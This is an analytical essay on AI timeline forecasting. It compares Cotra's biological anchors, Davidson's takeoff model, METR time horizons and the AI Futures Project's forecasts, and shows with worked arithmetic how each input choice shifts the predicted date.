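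The scale also has problems below its ceiling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were crossing that range may reflect the scale rather than improvement in the models.

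*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that is about five months of progress. Such an error would matter less if forecasters chose the required horizon using human times with the same error.

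### From a time horizon back to compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, combines time horizons with effective compute to forecast the arrival of its automated coder. A system meets the definition if the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In outline, its original model works as follows:

1. Estimate how fast effective compute is growing.
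2. Fit a curve that relates effective compute to time horizon. In the simplest case, each doubling of the horizon takes the same number of OOMs.
3. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need, and read the corresponding effective compute off the curve.
4. Simulate when effective compute will reach that level, including the help that AI systems give to researchers.

The forecaster still estimates a compute requirement, but now measures it from a model that exists. Suppose the best model has an 80% time horizon of four hours, and an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, which would take about three years at four months per doubling.

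In this example, the rate of algorithmic progress affects the compute figures but not the date. The table assumes that physical compute grows fivefold a year and uses an invented figure of 10^27 FLOP for training the four-hour model in 2026.

| | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Further effective compute needed | 3.5 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs |
| Requirement in 2020 FLOP | 2 × 10^33 | 10^36 |
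| Time until the automated coder | 3 years | 3 years |
| Time if physical compute stops growing now | 7.4 years | 5.7 years |

The requirement in 2020 FLOP differs by a factor of 500 between the columns, but the date is the same because it comes from the observed trend in horizons. This is an advantage over Cotra's method, though the last row shows that it lasts only while compute keeps growing as before. A forecaster who expects spending to level off still needs to know how much of the trend came from algorithms.

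Forecasters also need a measure of capability to define effective compute, so it isn't independent of the ability it is supposed to predict. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes this point and now displays progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. Its model sets the effective compute of August 2026 equal to a score of 161 and assumes the score was rising by 15 points a year. The group also calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

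Such an index tracks time horizons fairly closely. Ho and colleagues found that the earlier version explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. By extending the index's trend, they predict a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. However, a horizon given in weeks depends on whether a week means 168 hours or 40 hours of work. Their formula converts the score they expect for that date, 4.4, into about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks by the first definition and 48 by the second. The difference is about two doublings of the horizon, or eight months.

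### Kokotajlo's shorter requirement

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives other reasons for the earlier dates. The group switched to METR's newer task set and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5.

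A simple extrapolation from four hours shows how much each change matters:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Time at 5.5 months each | Time at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 10.6 | 58 months | 42 months |
| One year | 9.0 | 49 months | 36 months |

Cutting the requirement by two thirds, from three years to one, removes only 1.6 doublings and saves six to nine months, while the faster doubling saves 13 to 16 months. The shorter requirement saves even less time if progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the model takes 24 months to reach the one-year requirement and 27 months to reach the three-year requirement, a difference of three months.

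Forecasters have a reason to expect some acceleration, because a model that can match people at work of any length has an infinite horizon, and a steady exponential never becomes infinite. In the same example, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. According to the August update, people strongly disagree about how much the trend should accelerate with effective compute, so their forecasts can differ greatly.

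Kokotajlo kept his definition of an automated coder but, based on a general impression, lowered the METR score he thinks corresponds to it. This risks counting the same evidence twice, because the results for Opus 4.6 also supported the faster trend. Lowering the score is justified only if Opus 4.6 seemed more useful than expected from its measured horizon.

### Choosing the required ability

By August 2026, AI Futures Project itself called the uncertainty about the required horizon a huge weakness, and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. So it added two other ways to set the compute requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

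In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the endpoint from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months.

The present value matters much more, and nobody knows it well. Using uplift makes the threshold easier to define, but it also makes this starting point harder to measure. Anthropic's employees put uplift at 4 in a survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The extrapolation takes 13 months if the true value is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04.

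Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he guessed the inputs to each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried to choose them before looking at the results. Mother Jones reports that by November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

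A required horizon also needs a stated task type and success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. If the threshold were one year at 50% on such tasks, models could pass it in 2026 without being able to replace a company's programmers.

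Horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates based on benchmarks. A forecaster could allow for a constant ratio by requiring a longer horizon on METR's scale. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, and if so, extrapolating the benchmark trend gives too early a date. OpenAI also warns that the tasks behind its data may change, because its researchers may give agents different work as the models improve.

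Nobody can yet test directly whether a model has an 80% horizon of one year. A set of 50 year-long tasks, each done by two people, would take 100 person-years to prepare. By the time those people finished, models' horizons would have doubled several times. For now, the required horizon is a judgement, as Cotra's effective horizon was.

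## How each choice moves the forecast date

A disagreement about the requirement can span many orders of magnitude and still make little difference to the date, provided that effective compute is growing fast enough. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^*C* effective FLOP, TAI requires 10^*R*, and effective compute grows by *g* OOMs a year. Then

**years until the threshold = (R − C) / g**

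A forecaster who raises *R* by *d* OOMs adds *d*/*g* years to the wait.

Davidson's median requirement is 10^36 FLOP and Kokotajlo's, in 2021, was 3 × 10^29, a difference of 6.5 orders of magnitude. The table converts that difference into years at two rates of growth. The slow rate is close to what Cotra assumed in 2020. The fast rate combines Epoch AI's trend for physical compute with the central estimate of algorithmic progress in language models.

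| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, OOMs a year | 0.27 (spending doubles every 2 years, price halves every 2.5) | 0.70 (5 times a year) |
| Algorithms, OOMs a year | 0.12 (requirement halves every 2.5 years) | 0.48 (3 times a year) |
| Effective compute, *g* | 0.39 (2.5 times a year) | 1.18 (15 times a year) |
| Years for one OOM | 2.6 | 0.85 |
| Years for 6.5 OOMs | 17 | 5.5 |

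An error in the requirement shifts the forecast by the same number of years regardless of how far away the threshold is, whereas an error in *g* multiplies the whole wait. In 2020 the largest training run was about 12 OOMs short of Cotra's median, a gap that takes 31 years to close at the slow rate and 10 at the fast one. If about 4.4 OOMs remain in late 2026 (converting a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at threefold a year), the two rates give 11 years and 4. The choice of growth rate therefore matters less than it did in 2020, and the choice of requirement matters relatively more.

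The rule needs the growth rate around the forecast date, which may differ from today's. Each OOM takes more time to cover if spending levels off before then, and less if AI systems speed up research.

### Counting the same progress twice

The algorithmic term in effective compute equals one in the reference year, so that year has to be the one whose algorithms the compute requirement assumes. Otherwise the forecast counts some years of algorithmic progress twice or leaves them out.

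The Direct Approach gives a compute requirement for a 2022 training recipe, which already includes the algorithmic gain from 2020 to 2022. A forecaster who uses this requirement but multiplies physical compute by the algorithmic gain since 2020 counts those two years twice. If the gain is threefold a year, the forecaster overestimates effective compute by a factor of nine and sets the date about ten months too early.

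Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets users adjust investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement separately. A user who enters Cotra's requirement for 2020 algorithms but counts algorithmic progress only from 2022 leaves out two years of gains and gets a date ten months too late.

In general, the error in the forecast date is the number of mismatched years times the share of growth that comes from algorithms. That share is 31% in the slow case and 41% in the fast one, so each mismatched year moves the date by four or five months.

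Mixing the two ways of accounting for better algorithms causes a larger error. Cotra's requirement falls each year as algorithms improve, and Davidson's effective compute rises for the same reason, so a forecaster who compares the two counts every year of progress twice. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, the forecast date is seven years too early at slow growth and three years too early at fast growth.

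### How Cotra got 2052

Cotra's July 2020 draft gives a median of 2052 for the year in which somebody could afford to train a transformative model. She rounded this to 2050 for TAI itself because she thought the reasons to expect it earlier and later roughly cancelled out. She considered medians as early as 2040 and as late as 2080 plausible.

On the supply side, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until spending grew only as fast as the largest economy, at about 3% a year. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

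For algorithms, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 16 months. The same study reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years. A broader comparison of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

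She also put a ceiling on the total gain, which differs by anchor:

| Anchor | Halving time | Most that algorithms can save | Median requirement in 2020 | Median requirement in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 |
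| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 10^38 | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 10^41 | 10^36 |

The ceilings on algorithmic progress matter as much as the halving times but have received much less attention. At the listed rates, algorithmic progress would reach its ceiling between 2040 and 2053, depending on the anchor. After that, only cheaper hardware and economic growth would raise effective compute, by about 0.13 OOMs a year, so each further OOM would take 7.5 years. The slow rate of 0.39 is therefore too high for the years around Cotra's median. If algorithmic efficiency instead tripled each year, it would have reached the medium-horizon ceiling by 2026.

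### Barnett's objection

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett accepts Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement as a starting point but disputes how she turns it into dates. He mainly objects that she uses single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so the spread of her final dates reflects uncertainty about the requirement but not about growth. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, made the same criticism.

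With a gap of 12 OOMs, a growth rate of 0.39 OOMs per year gives a wait of 31 years. If the forecaster thinks that rates of 0.3 and 0.5 are also plausible, the wait could be anywhere from 24 to 40 years, even if the compute requirement is known exactly.

Barnett separately thought that a 2.5-year halving time for hardware prices was too optimistic. Prices had halved about every 3.5 years in the previous decade, and supercomputers had also been improving more slowly. Cotra gave more weight to the longer and faster historical trend, and to a new Nvidia chip that was much better than its predecessor. Barnett found neither reason convincing and thought there was about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. He concluded that the distribution of dates should be wider and later.

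A halving time of 3.5 years would lower *g* only from 0.39 to 0.36, which adds about three years to a 12-OOM wait. The slower rate matters much more late in the century, when Cotra's other two sources of growth have nearly stopped. With hardware alone, one OOM takes 8 years at her rate and nearly 12 at Barnett's, so Barnett directs the objection at claims about what developers will be able to afford by 2100, including Karnofsky's. A commenter adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles only about every 25 years. On those trends, one generation of factories would cost as much as the entire gross world product by about 2080.

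Kokotajlo replied that wider uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so Barnett's main point should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. He also expected the price of compute for AI training to fall faster than the price of compute in general, at least for some years, because of specialised chips, better networks and lower-precision arithmetic. Barnett was right that Cotra's range of dates was too narrow, but Kokotajlo has so far been right about the direction, since growth has been faster than her point estimates.

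### Cotra's update of 2022

Two years after the draft, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040. She gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. At slow growth, ten years correspond to 3.9 orders of magnitude.

Part of the change came from correcting the starting point. She had underestimated how many operations a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 because newer chips were better, another 2.5 because large companies pay less than the rental price, and 1.5 because developers used their chips more efficiently. Together, these corrections make the number of operations per dollar nearly ten times higher, which moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

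The most important change was to the target. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, and scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, since AI systems that could do this would soon help develop the remaining capabilities. Such a model could be smaller, and it might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so developers could train it on shorter tasks. She added a version of the short-horizon anchor with a horizon of about one second, the level of a pure language model. Her original range averaged 32 seconds, so this change alone lowers the anchor by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

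She also dropped the assumption that spending and research follow fixed trends, since profitable AI would attract more investment and early systems could help with the research.

The Chinchilla result implies that a brain-sized network needs roughly nine times as much data, which moves the forecast date 2.4 years later at slow growth and almost exactly cancels the correction to hardware prices. One commenter draws the opposite conclusion from the same result, that an artificial network with plenty of data could be much smaller than a brain. Animals can't easily double the data they learn from, because that would take a longer life or faster senses, so evolution may have built brains that are larger than they would need to be if data were plentiful.

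Commenters also noticed that her new probabilities rise by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only one point a year in the following decade. Cotra answered that spending can grow quickly only while it is still small. Under the rule, the chance that TAI arrives in a given year is the probability per OOM of requirement multiplied by the number of OOMs that developers cover that year, so the yearly chance falls when growth slows, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about the requirement. But one commenter objected that such a sharp drop makes sense only if growth is almost certain to slow right around 2040, and that accounting for uncertainty about the timing would smooth it out.

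### Forecasts from a tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, provided a different set of inputs. Its participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and leaves her requirement unchanged. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

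| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

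The median forecast date would be about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs and after 2100 with the most conservative. These inputs correspond to a 90% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median answers.

The 40-year delay comes from slower growth after algorithmic progress stops and from a lower starting point. The rates in the table add up to similar expected growth in effective compute, 0.30 OOMs a year for the superforecasters and 0.36 for Cotra. But most of the superforecasters' growth comes from algorithms, and once Cotra's ceilings stop that progress, growth falls to 0.11 OOMs a year for them and 0.24 for her. Multiplying FLOP per dollar by the cost of the largest run gives starting points of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the superforecasters and 3.8 × 10^27 for Cotra, a difference of 2.2 OOMs. Covering that difference takes seven years at 0.30 OOMs a year and twenty at 0.11.

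Hadshar finds that spending growth explains more of the delay than any other input. The comparison is rough because the tournament's questions were somewhat different. The price question was about a chip's retail price at release, and the algorithm question was about image classification. The long-run rates for prices and spending were also extrapolated from forecasts for 2024 and 2050.

By 2023, the superforecasters' figures for price and spending were too low, although they forecast later than Cotra did and for an earlier year. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. That is 20 times more than the superforecasters' two figures imply for 2024, and about an eighth of what the figures in Cotra's column imply for 2025.

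The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output either. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They must have expected a much higher compute requirement than Cotra's, or doubted that affordable compute would lead to TAI. The direct question defined TAI by economic growth of more than 15% in a year. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, so part of their doubt was about AI's effect on the economy.

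### Kokotajlo's run of Davidson's model

Davidson's model is available online with adjustable inputs, and Kokotajlo tried it with the requirement he had used in 2021. He changed three inputs:

- the requirement for AGI, from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP
- the effective FLOP gap, from four OOMs to two, since a lower requirement probably means a smaller gap
- the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better

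In the simulation, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. Runaway progress begins in mid-2028, about when Kokotajlo had expected it.

This is 15 years before Davidson's median of 2043, close to the 17 years the rule predicts at slow growth, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Growth in Davidson's model speeds up as AI takes over research, so the last few OOMs before 10^36 take much less time than the slow rate implies, and the lower requirement alone should move the date by less than 17 years. Doubling the returns to software research makes up some of the difference. The run shows only that Kokotajlo's requirement and date were consistent with each other. It isn't evidence for the lower requirement, because he supplied that figure himself.

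### What went wrong, according to the 2026 retrospective

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, even though most of her premises have held up, because she underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 200%. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they didn't account for developers training their models for longer. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute contributing a factor of 3.6 and algorithms a factor of 3.

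Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6-fold a year. This may be a slip, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. Cotra's halving times imply about 2.5-fold a year, and at 3.6-fold her forecast would have covered 12 orders of magnitude by 2042.

Her record up to 2025 supports his diagnosis. She expected a dollar to buy 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and four times as much in 2025, so her billion-dollar training run would have used 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The match was partly luck, because her price per operation was about ten times too high and actual spending was probably well below $1 billion. She expected algorithms to improve roughly fourfold over the five years. At threefold a year, they improved 243-fold, so her forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.1 for physical compute.

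Alexander argues that better numbers for algorithms alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Starting from 2025, with constant growth rates and the requirement kept at 10^35 FLOP, Cotra's inputs give 2045. Her own forecast is seven years later, mostly because her curves level off. Correcting only the algorithms gives 2033. Correcting only physical compute, assuming it keeps growing fivefold a year, gives 2034, and correcting both gives 2030. Algorithms explain nearly all of the error that had accumulated by 2025, but for the years after that, the two corrections move the date by about the same amount.

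A 2033 date also requires removing Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic savings. By then, algorithms would have saved more than 6 OOMs, twice what she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. If we keep the ceiling, a training run has to reach 10^32 physical FLOP however quickly algorithms improve. Under her spending and price assumptions, that doesn't happen until 2045, so faster progress alone would not have changed the date. Her mistake was at least as much about the limit of algorithmic progress as about its speed.

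**The 2030 date also depends on a lower compute requirement.** Alexander treats the choice of anchor as almost irrelevant, partly because the high and low anchors cancel out. As evidence that the conversion was to blame, he points out that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth figures. That result comes from John Crox's 2025 rerun of the model, *Takeoff speeds update*. Crox raised growth from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, but he also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP because he thought existing AI could probably already automate 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. With both changes, the model gives a mean date of 2030 for full automation of the economy, with 2026 in an aggressive scenario and 2035 in a conservative one.

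The rule can separate the two changes. Starting from the largest run of 2022, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and ignoring any help from AI, it gives these dates:

| | Requirement of 10^36 | Requirement of 10^32 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 2051 | 2041 |
| Growth of 12 times a year | 2033 | 2029 |

Together, the changes bring the date forward by 22 years. Growth accounts for 18 of them if we change it first and 12 if we change it second, which leaves 4 to 10 years for the requirement. So between about 55% and 83% of the shift comes from the conversion to a date, and the rest comes from the requirement. Alexander is right that the conversion mattered more, but the requirement also mattered. His remark that the difference between horizons hardly matters is too strong, because the medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 18 years at slow growth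 and 6 at fast growth.

Crox's lower compute requirement is less certain than his growth figures. He inferred it from a rough judgement of how much research today's AI can do and from Davidson's assumptions about how the compute needed for a few per cent of tasks relates to the compute needed for all of them.

### Replies to the retrospective

One commenter doubts that a single wrong input explains the result. The commenter suggests that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, social pressure might have led her to adjust another input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only one available. He said the date would have been far too late even if she had used the study's rate unchanged. The rule gives a similar result, since a 16-month halving time raises *g* from 0.39 to 0.50,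 which moves the end of a 12-OOM wait only from 2051 to 2044.

The commenter answered that the 2022 update contained about five changes that moved the forecast date earlier, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had also attributed her changes mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. This is a good argument that the model was flexible enough to produce an earlier date in 2020, but it isn't evidence that anybody used that flexibility to reach a date chosen in advance.

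Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he doesn't admit that his intuition came first and the inputs afterwards, since the same model could produce 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo replied that experimenting with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he accepts that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. An outsider who sees only the final date can't tell whether the forecaster chose the inputs to fit it. Publishing each input separately, as Cotra did, helps because others can later find the one that was wrong.

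Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay AGI by a year or two, since a rich company could buy the data centres cheaply and carry on. A commenter replied that without investment in chip factories, the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. Both can be right, depending on how long the slump lasts. If the compute for the largest run stood still for two years while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the delay would be about 14 months. If that compute never grew again, the 4.4 OOMs that remain in the example at the start would take nine years instead of four.

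### The choices side by side

The table at the end applies the rule to five choices a forecaster must make. Three of them should not move the date if the forecaster applies them consistently. A stricter reading of "2020 algorithms" raises the requirement, but it also raises the measured gain since 2020 by the same factor. A later reference year lowers both. If the requirement includes experiments and failed runs, the available compute should include them too. For these three choices, the table shows how many years off the forecast would be if the forecaster changed only one side of the comparison.

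The other two choices, the target and the exchange rate, change the forecast itself. The exchange rate is a matter of fact, but nobody knows it well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and calls them almost exactly the same. Over six years, even the difference between 6 and 8 months adds up to 0.9 OOMs. The table understates the effect of this choice, because a faster rate also raises future growth. Suppose the largest run in late 2026 uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, physical compute grows fivefold a year, and the requirement is 10^35 in 2020 FLOP. The wait is nearly seven years if algorithmic progress is 1.57-fold a year, just under four years if it is threefold, and nine months if it is tenfold. AI Futures Project avoids much of this problem by setting its requirement from the time horizons of existing models.

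All the figures in years are calculated using *g* = 0.39 for slow growth and *g* = 1.18 for fast growth. The last column gives the basis for each OOM range.

| Choice | Range in OOMs | Years at slow growth | Years at fast growth | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of "fixed algorithms": published methods or cheap compute | 1.7 to 7 | 4 to 18 | 1.4 to 6 | Source: Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the split between model size and data, at 10^25 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^36 |
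| Target: from TAI to AGI, or from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them | 1 to 4 | 2.6 to 10 | 0.9 to 3.4 | Source: Davidson's judgements |
| Counting rule: whether to include compute used to generate training data | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.8 to 7 | 0.3 to 2.3 | Low end: arithmetic, if the omitted part is half of the total. High end: source, Erben and colleagues on AlphaGo Zero |
| Exchange rate from 2020 to 2026 | 3 to 4.8 | 8 to 12 | 2.6 to 4.1 | Low end: judgement, 1.5 OOMs either side of threefold a year. High end: sources, the spread of published estimates without catch-up rates |
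| Reference year: a mismatch of two years | 0.24 (slow) or 0.95 (fast) | 0.6 | 0.8 | Arithmetic |
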